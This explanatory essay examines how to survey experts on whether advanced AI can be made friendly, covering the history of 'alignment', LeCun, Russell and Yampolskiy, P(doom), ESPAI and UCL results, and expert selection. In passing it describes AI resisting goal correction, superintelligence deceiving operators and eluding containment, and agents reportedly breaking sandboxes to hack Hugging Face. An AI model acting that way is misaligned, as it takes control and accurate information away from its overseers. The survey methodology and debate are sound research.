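# Surveying experts on whether advanced AI can be made friendly

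## What friendly AI means and which positions experts take

Friendly AI is advanced AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. The phrase is about 25 years old, and most researchers now pursue the same goal under the name "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Experts disagree about whether this is possible. Some expect advanced AI to remain a controllable tool. Some think friendliness is achievable but will take a lot of work, some think nobody can control a system much smarter than people, and others consider the question premature or badly posed.

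The number of experts who hold a view does not establish whether it is right. In September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day.

### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" while he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an April 2001 mailing-list post, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he had paused a longer paper the previous September to write a small subpaper on the subject. It ended up more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He released the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on 15 June.

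Yudkowsky's definition of friendly AI covers "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It concerns outward behaviour, so it allows any internal design that produces the right behaviour. The behaviour must also stay friendly however capable the system becomes. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such solutions would eventually fail.

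He admitted that he had no full list of the behaviours that count as friendly, and expected twenty futurists to give twenty different answers. He partly addressed this by tying friendliness to the AI's job and to the facts. For example, if a country were bitterly divided over which side of the road to drive on, a friendly AI controlling traffic would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, because both factions ultimately want fewer accidents.

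The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), illustrates how an AI could be unfriendly without malice. In its example, an AI in a car factory has one absolute goal, painting cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI predicts that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green. That is a bad result by its present goal, so it resists the change. The proposed remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what its programmers want, so that it would treat a correction as new information. The institute thought this would take little effort compared with building the AI, but it concluded only that Friendly AI "looks possible".

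Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook brought the idea of friendly AI into the mainstream, and Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* was quoting the book's description by January 2013. The name changed in late 2014. A MIRI insider recalls in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* that MIRI's drafts still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. That November, Russell published an essay, quoted on a Future of Humanity Institute page, urging the field to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) followed on 23 December. The agenda itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which means almost the same as "friendly".

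Nobody seems sure who coined the new term. The MIRI insider remembers Russell suggesting it, but another participant in the thread asked Russell in person, and he denied it. By the end of 2015, Yudkowsky was calling his own phrase an "old term" in his glossary entry *Friendly AI*. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the later spread of "alignment" through a research newsletter and the Alignment Forum, both in 2018, to Wikipedia and a popular book in 2020.

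The two words are not exact synonyms, though. "Alignment" can mean getting an AI to pursue whatever goal somebody picks, or it can also include picking a good goal. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* calls these "aimability" and "goalcraft". Its author's informal Twitter polls split about evenly between the narrow and broad readings, though such polls are poor evidence about anyone who didn't see them. The ambiguity matters for a survey because somebody who expects AI to obey its owners perfectly, and expects the owners to be tyrants, could answer "yes" to "can we align AI?" and "no" to "can we make AI friendly?"

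### Four positions

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that advanced AI will stay a controllable tool. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun blamed the "leaky" sandboxes (sealed test environments) and said the agents had done exactly what people asked.

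LeCun's main reason is that people will go on setting the tasks. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he compares them to research assistants who may be smarter than their professor and says "we will still be their boss". At a Seoul press event in October 2026, covered by the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

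LeCun's confidence that advanced AI can be made friendly rests partly on engineers building something different from what most of them are building now, so "friendly by default" is too simple a label for his position. In a talk that *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasted them with today's large language models, where safety comes from fine-tuning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his warning that agents which cannot predict the results of their actions might be dangerous. These views put him closer than the headlines suggest to the people who want more safety work.

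Russell holds that people can make advanced AI friendly with enough work. He thinks the danger comes from ordinary optimisation. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't limit them. For example, a route planner told to minimise travel time, with no mention of fuel, will choose a route that uses any amount of extra fuel to save a second. If people care about a neglected variable, they will hate the result even though it is what they asked for, as King Midas did.

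That kind of problem looks like one for engineers, and Russell has given several reasons to think they can solve it. Companies have a commercial motive, since customers don't want a household robot that misreads its owner. Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works, and machines can draw on a vast literature to do it. A cautious machine that starts out unsure what people want would also have reason to ask before doing anything serious.

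Soares and Fallenstein take the same position as Russell but are much less optimistic. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have incentives to take resources from humans and to deceive its operators. They want an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, a formal specification of good goals, and an agent that helps its programmers fix their mistakes. They also want a theory of why the design works, in addition to successful tests, because a very capable system may find strategies that no tester imagined. Russell and these two would presumably give the same answer on a questionnaire while expecting quite different amounts of work.

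Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the leading proponent of the strict view that no amount of work will secure lasting control over advanced AI. The main reason is that the AI would be far more capable than the people trying to control it. As *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) puts the case, laws and sanctions presume that somebody can enforce them, and a true superintelligence "might simply elude constraint". It could foresee each attempt to limit it, or talk people into complying, and a kill switch is reassuring only while the machine still makes mistakes.

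This is a strong argument about containment, but a system that nobody could switch off might still have goals that match people's. Those who believe friendly AI is impossible therefore also need to argue that nobody can reliably give such a system good goals before it escapes human control.

Many people who sound like Yampolskiy hold a weaker view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that considers switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment irreversible, because nobody could regain control or change its goals afterwards. This view allows that alignment might be solved first. Yudkowsky, now one of the most famous pessimists, mainly doubts that humanity will find a solution in time with its present methods. A survey that offers only "possible" and "impossible" as answers could count him under either.

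The last position is to reject the question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considered it premature, suggesting that the relevant breakthroughs were centuries away, and Russell's 2014 essay was partly a reply to him. Brooks's objection now looks weak, at least for control in the everyday sense, which was a practical problem for OpenAI by July 2026.

The complaint that the question is badly posed has held up better. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the religious undertones of talk about superintelligence and asks whether people can know the ways of an omniscient being. On this view, ethicists should attend to the "small" problems of existing AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues instead that people lose control of things all the time, at many levels, and can recover if other systems absorb the failure. It doesn't treat loss of control as science fiction or as a single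 event that either happens or doesn't. Someone who holds this view can't honestly answer yes or no to a question about controlling AI.

None of these positions determines a person's views on timing or policy. The Singularity Institute and its successor both treated friendliness as achievable with work. In 2001 the institute believed that true AI was possible within ten years, and admitted that this was not a conservative estimate. In its 2014 agenda, the successor committed only to "one day".

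Experts' policy positions vary at least as much. Russell wrote in 2014 that regulating basic research seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Twelve years of AI progress may explain part of the difference. Guardrails are worth having only if control is still attainable, so Bengio probably agrees with the Russell of 2014 that control is possible, even though their policy positions differ. Conversely, a person who thinks friendly AI is impossible and a person who thinks it needs another thirty years can both support a pause. Asking experts what governments should do is therefore a bad way to find out what they think is possible.

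### Doomers, worriers and dismissers

People who follow the debate often use a rougher scheme with three camps. "Doomers" think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity on the present course. Many of them believe that intelligence has a core ingredient that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and that safety methods that work on AIs without it will fail on the first AI that has it. "Worriers" take catastrophe seriously for many reasons, including misuse, political instability and rogue systems, and are less sure of any one scenario. "Dismissers" think the risk should play no part in policy. People usually count Yudkowsky as a doomer and LeCun as a dismisser.

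This overview is useful for a newcomer, but it gives no numbers because nobody systematically surveyed experts to produce it. One version includes a guess that most people in AI safety and policy are worriers, but that is one person's impression of the people they have encountered.

Even with a list, it would be hard to count the experts in each camp, because the camps overlap. Worriers reportedly put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from under 0.1% to over 90%, so a worrier at the low end is hard to tell from a dismisser, and one at the high end from a doomer. Dismissers also disagree with each other. Some think dangerous AI is far away, some think alignment will be easy, some accept that the danger may be real but think every proposed remedy is worse, and a few wouldn't mind if AI replaced humanity. Two dismissers can therefore give opposite answers when asked whether advanced AI will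 be friendly. There is also no reason to expect exactly three groups; Severin Field's survey of AI experts found two viewpoints.

### The basic vocabulary of a survey

Suppose a professional society uses a survey to find out what the 1,000 AI researchers in a small country think about friendly AI. These researchers are the *target population*, meaning everyone whose opinion the survey is meant to describe.

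The society has no list of all 1,000, but it has the names of 700 who published at a conference in the past three years. This list is the *sampling frame*. The missing 300 are mostly company engineers who never publish. The society draws 200 names at random from the list and sends each person a questionnaire. These 200 people are the *sample*. Fifty reply, so the *response rate* is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

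Thirty of the fifty choose "achievable with enough work", and the society announces that 60% of the country's AI researchers hold this position. It knows only that 60% of the fifty respondents do. The random draw gives it good grounds to treat the 200 as typical of the 700, within the limits of chance, but not to assume that the 150 people who didn't answer think like the fifty who did, or that the 300 engineers outside the list think like the researchers on it.

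## Asking questions that separate the positions

The imaginary society in the last example offered its members the answer "achievable with enough work". Somebody could honestly choose it while thinking that the work will take fifty years and that advanced AI will arrive in ten. The question "can advanced AI be made friendly?" contains at least five smaller ones, and anyone who wants to tell the positions apart has to ask them separately:

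- Is it possible at all, given unlimited time?
- How hard is it?
- What happens by default, if developers make no special effort?
- Will people manage it in time, before somebody builds advanced AI?
- How bad would failure be?

| Position | Possible? | How hard? | By default? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a controllable tool | Yes | Ordinary engineering | Mostly fine, since engineers build for safety anyway | Yes |
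| Achievable with work | Yes | Hard | Probably harmful | Depends on the effort |
| Achievable, but not at the present pace | Yes | Extremely hard | Catastrophe | Probably not |
| Impossible | No | No amount of work is enough | Loss of control | No |
| Question is badly posed | Declines to answer | | | |

LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about nearly everything on this subject, but both would say that friendly AI is possible. A survey with only that question would put them in the same group. If the only question were whether people will achieve it in time, Yudkowsky would be grouped with Yampolskiy instead.

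The table has no column for how bad failure would be because people in the same row can disagree about that. Someone who expects the first advanced systems to misbehave may also expect the rest of society to contain the damage.

### Why P(doom) is not enough

Many surveys and interviewers ask for a single number instead. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes from unfriendly advanced AI, P(doom) is the product of three other probabilities:

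P(doom) = P(somebody builds it) × P(it is unfriendly, if built) × P(catastrophe, if it is unfriendly)

Suppose three experts all put P(doom) for this century at 5%. Ana is certain that somebody will build advanced AI and that an unfriendly one would be catastrophic, but she thinks alignment is easy and has only a 5% chance of failing. Ben thinks alignment has a 50% chance of failing and that failure would be fatal, but he gives only a 10% chance that anybody builds advanced AI this century. Chloe is certain that somebody will build it and agrees with Ben about the odds of alignment failing, but she thinks people would have a 90% chance of recovering from a failure. Although all three report the same P(doom), only Ana thinks advanced AI will probably be friendly.

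A high P(doom) is more informative. A product of three probabilities can reach 90% only if each of them is at least 90%, so somebody with a P(doom) of 90% must expect advanced AI to arrive, to be unfriendly and to have terrible results. P(doom) is therefore a decent way to identify doomers, but it sorts everyone else badly. Even among doomers, it can't distinguish those who think friendly AI is impossible from those who think humanity will run out of time. In practice its meaning is even less clear, because people also count disasters in which humans misuse much weaker AI, for example to design a virus.

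### What ESPAI asked about alignment

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers several of the smaller questions. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in October 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The group put most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the questionnaire short.

One block of questions is directly about alignment. Respondents first read an extract from Russell's 2014 essay, which includes the argument about neglected variables and King Midas and the claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. They then answered three questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces both the extract and the answers.

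The first question was whether the argument points at an important problem. Of 1,322 people, 13% put it among the most important problems in the field, 41% called it very important, 32% moderately important and 9% unimportant, and 5% said it wasn't a real problem.

When asked how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI, 21% of respondents said "much harder", 36% said "harder", 30% said about as hard, and 13% said easier or much easier.

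Respondents were much more divided on how valuable it is to work on the problem today. About 31% considered it more valuable than work on other AI problems, 39% equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Many of them therefore consider the problem important and hard but don't think it deserves priority now. The survey can't show why. They may think advanced AI is far away, that nobody can do useful work until it is closer, or that enough people are already working on it.

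These answers are good evidence that few AI researchers regard alignment as trivial, but much weaker evidence about the positions in the table. The meaning of "harder than other problems in AI" depends on how hard the respondent thinks those other problems are. More importantly, AI Impacts never asked whether the problem has a solution. Yampolskiy and somebody who expects a solution after ten years of serious research would both have to choose "much harder". ESPAI therefore gives no estimate of how many researchers think friendly AI is impossible.

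The AI Impacts survey also touches on what happens by default, asking how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of respondents considered it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait for which the median answer fell below "even chance". However, the questions concern "at least some" systems, so a respondent who expects one badly designed system among thousands of good ones should still answer "very likely".

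In a separate question, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a person may find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and readers can't tell which from the answers.

### One outcome question and three extinction questions

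Nearly all respondents also estimated how advanced AI would affect humanity in the long run. AI Impacts told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible outcomes. On average they gave 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral", 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

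Many respondents gave some weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. A newspaper could truthfully report either that two-thirds of AI researchers expect a good outcome or that 38% see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction.

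AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
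| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% combines these three questions with the 38% from the outcome question.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the respondents who saw the first wording. Both figures are correct, but "the typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" leave very different impressions. Neither shows how much the respondents disagree, which matters most when counting positions.

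The answers about control are logically inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave higher answers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 3.2 percentage points between the means, which is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference that random assignment alone would produce). The 2022 survey, with far fewer people, showed a gap in the same direction, 20.5% against 15.7%. Mentioning control probably made a particular story easier to imagine, which made it seem more likely.

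The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, though. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, with few in between. The median doubled from 5% to 10% because the share of people answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, just past half.

The hundred-year deadline made little difference. Either respondents think most of the danger falls within this century or so, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

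### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The gap between the two extinction questions is a mild example. ESPAI's questions about timing produced much bigger framing effects.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly seventy years is hard to justify. The gap may not come entirely from that one word, because the occupation group first had to consider examples such as truck drivers and surgeons, and only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

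Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Some respondents were given dates and estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by each one. Their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were given probabilities and estimated the dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who received the ordinary question.

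If AI researchers are equally suggestible, ESPAI's 5% may mean very little. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics. Somebody who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also answered 10% or 50%, and they presumably didn't mean a tiny chance either. And respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents' figures, although they had probably met more examples of unlikely disasters.

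Those are good reasons to think that most respondents who wrote 5% meant a real danger. They don't show that 5% is a precise measurement, and Grace doesn't claim that it is. The simplest way to settle this would be to give a random half of AI researchers the lightning examples, which AI Impacts did not do in 2023.

Vague words also make surveys hard to compare. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare ESPAI with a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers. In that survey, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. In ESPAI, a majority gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. The two groups may differ in their views, but someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly call it either plausible or implausible.

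### The dispute over ESPAI

News coverage of the survey in January 2024 mostly reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked being told to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

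Dietterich is right that a reader who forgets the assumption will misreport the answer. But the assumption is useful because it separates "will anyone build it?" from "will it be friendly?", and Ben's 5% shows how the two get mixed without it. The assumption also can't explain the alarming figures, because the three extinction questions did not include it and their means were higher, between 14% and 19%, against 9% for the question that did. Part of that gap probably comes from the format, since people who divided 100% among five outcomes could put some kinds of disempowerment under "on balance bad", which was not an option in the extinction questions.

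Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions dealt in "baseless speculation" about extinction and didn't specify the mechanism, what the AI could do or when it could do it. The three randomly assigned wordings partly address this, since one names a mechanism, loss of control, and another sets a deadline. Adding the mechanism raised the estimates, so vagueness about mechanisms probably didn't inflate them. None of the wordings specifies how capable the AI is, so that part of his complaint stands.

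Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to back up their answers. AI Impacts largely accepts this. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and lists their inconsistency among the survey's main weaknesses. She argues that even rough guesses refute the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to act on somebody's guesses, and she would rather they used those of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

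Her defence is sufficient for counting positions, because respondents to a survey of opinion need only report what they believe, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Anyone who wanted to use the 5% as an estimate of the actual danger would need a stronger defence.

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funders, several of whom support work on existential risk, influenced the questions. But the survey doesn't appear to have been designed to produce only alarming answers, since 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

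The most serious weakness, which Grace raises herself, is that the extinction questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and Grace says AI researchers often seem more worried about those. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the answers.

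### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a survey on a similar scale and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers. They objected that ESPAI treated researchers as forecasters and asked them for the probability of a catastrophe, which left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

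The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. The team saw this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and in policy.

The two surveys are compatible because UCL asked for each person's *greatest* worry, while ESPAI asked how *likely* a catastrophe is. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, but most would probably agree that a fire is possible, and many have insurance. Similarly, a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

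In AI Impacts' ESPAI survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario they were asked about. In the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

It also matters that UCL's question was open. People who write their own answer mention whatever comes to mind first, while a direct question about extinction makes everyone consider it, so neither method is neutral. Researchers' answers to an open question show what they spend their time worrying about. A direct question lets them report opinions they hold but wouldn't have brought up.

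The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction fears are a small part of researchers' concerns. But he also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group, 4.0%, worried about alignment or control. The "advanced AI" category got 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. The team put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" in a separate category for unspecified safety fears. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Together, existential risk, alignment, advanced AI and disempowerment come to at most 10.4%, and perhaps less, because one answer could count in several categories. For a study of friendly AI, that is a better figure than 3%, though it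 is still a small minority.

We can learn almost nothing from the UCL figures about whether the other 90% think AI can be made friendly. Someone who worries most about criminals using AI might think alignment is easy, impossible or not worth discussing. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. This is doubtful, since 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

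Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry, but only about 5% of them did, compared with 1% of those who didn't consider it inevitable. The result might be different today if the rapid progress since 2024 has convinced more researchers that AGI is coming.

### When a question about timing became an answer about danger

Both questions in the UCL case concerned risk, but Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, drew a conclusion about risk from a poll that didn't mention it. In March 2016, the AAAI sent his one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for their long and significant records in the field. Etzioni gave the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, and asked, "When do you think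 we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty Fellows replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

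Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about any threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the people who see no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that few people would ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They added that the same data could have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

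Etzioni answered that the three of them agreed on the need for data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details, but he didn't explain how a date could show that something is safe.

His inference fails because timing and danger are separate questions. Somebody can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and think preparations must start now, as the blog Slate Star Codex noted in a discussion of the 2016 ESPAI. The same discussion cited earlier research that found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and considering it dangerous. Only the 25% of Fellows who chose "never" gave an answer that implies anything about danger, because superintelligence can't hurt anyone if it is never built. Even they may think that it would be extremely dangerous if it were possible.

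Dafoe and Russell were not entirely careful either. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This measures expected harm, but it combines catastrophe with less severe outcomes. In ESPAI 2023, respondents on average gave "on balance bad" twice the probability of "extremely bad". A respondent could therefore give the two outcomes a combined 15% while considering extinction fairly unlikely.

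### A model set of questions

A short questionnaire can avoid most of these problems. It should begin with two definitions. "Advanced AI" means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "friendly" means that it reliably acts in humanity's interest. It then needs five questions:

1. *How likely is it that somebody will build advanced AI by 2100?* (a percentage)
2. *Suppose somebody does. Given as much time as they needed, could people make it friendly?* (yes, probably, probably not, no)
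3. *How much work would that take, beyond what companies would do anyway to sell a good product?* (almost none, some, about as much as building the AI itself, far more than that, no amount would be enough)
4. *Suppose somebody builds advanced AI by 2100. How likely is it that the first such systems will be friendly?* (a percentage)
5. *Suppose they are not friendly. How likely is it that they cause human extinction? How likely is it that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future?* (two percentages)

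Each question should also offer "I have no view" and "the question is badly posed", with space to explain the second. The UCL team deliberately left "AGI" undefined in its survey, and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. Some of them were probably undecided and others may have thought the term meaningless, but both groups had only the middle option, so the results can't distinguish them.

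The third question also covers what happens by default, because anybody who answers "almost none" expects ordinary commercial development to produce friendly AI. The fourth and fifth questions again assume that somebody builds advanced AI, so people who doubt this can still answer them, having recorded their doubts in the first question. Ana, Ben and Chloe, who gave the same P(doom), would now give clearly different answers. A researcher who still wants P(doom) can calculate it by multiplying the answers, as long as they make clear that the result leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI.

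The percentage boxes should accept decimals so that respondents can enter a one-in-a-million chance. It would also help to ask a random half of respondents how likely the first systems are to be *friendly*, and the other half how likely they are to be *unfriendly*. The two averages should add up to about 100%. If they add up to 120%, the extra 20 points roughly show how much the wording matters.

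Survey designers should test the questions on a few researchers before sending them to thousands. AI Impacts does this by having test respondents think aloud while they fill in the survey. The definitions need more work if a respondent says that friendly AI is impossible and then gives it a 60% chance of arriving in time.

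## Deciding who counts as an expert

Even a good questionnaire can give very different results depending on who receives it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 24% chance that advanced AI would end in an existential catastrophe, while members of the Greek AI society, who could also reasonably be called experts, gave it 6%.

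No organisation licenses or registers experts on friendly AI, so anyone surveying them needs a rule for choosing whom to include. The choice of rule usually favours one side of the debate, often unintentionally.

### Six rules for drawing up a list

| Rule | Who gets in | Who stays out | Position likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication at leading venues | Academic researchers, many of them students | Engineers who never publish, most philosophers and policy specialists | No firm position |
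| Citation rank | Senior researchers with famous work | Younger researchers, people in new fields | Moderate optimism |
| Membership of a learned society | Mostly academics, including many from older branches of AI | Most company staff | "The question is premature" |
| Employment at a frontier laboratory | People who build the most capable systems | Critics who would refuse to work there | "Achievable with work" |
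| Specialist work on AI safety | People who study the problem full time | People who looked at the problem and dismissed it | "Achievable, but hard" or "not in time" |
| Nomination by peers | People whom the first few participants respect | Everyone outside their circle | Whatever the first few believe |

The last column is partly guesswork, because surveys that used different rules have mostly asked different questions.

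Surveys often choose experts by publication because the rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for favouritism. For example, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers 524 researchers who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading AI conferences. AI Impacts used the same kind of rule for ESPAI. An accepted paper is good evidence that someone can do machine-learning research, but it doesn't show that they have ever considered whether a much more capable system would do what people want.

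O'Donovan and colleagues sampled a broader group for their UCL survey. They collected 165,226 names from AI papers on a public preprint server and invited 99,516 of those people. They chose this source because many researchers in companies and the public sector post their work there. But the list also included scientists who merely use AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. Thirty-two respondents said their jobs didn't involve AI at all.

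Ranking people by citations favours work that has had decades to accumulate them, so it is a better way to find people who know how AI used to be done than people who know how it is done now.

Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI, know things that outsiders don't, including how unreleased models behave. But they are self-selected, because someone convinced that nobody can control advanced AI has good reason not to apply for a job building it. AI safety specialists are self-selected too, since few people spend a career on a danger they don't believe in. Counting only safety specialists as experts would include Yampolskiy but probably exclude LeCun, although both have thought about the subject for years.

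Some surveys combine several of these rules by inviting a hand-picked list. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* describes a 2023 survey of this kind, sent to 92 leading experts from laboratories, universities and civil society. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with each of the 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. This result is useful to somebody drafting safety standards, but it is weak evidence that experts in general agree, because people who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to be on a list of AGI safety experts.

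### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, show most clearly how much the choice of experts matters, because they asked all four groups the same questions and published each group's results.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, which Müller organised. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers and sent out the questionnaire through its mailing list. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, whom Müller and Bostrom wrote to and whom Dafoe and Russell later quoted in arguing against Etzioni.

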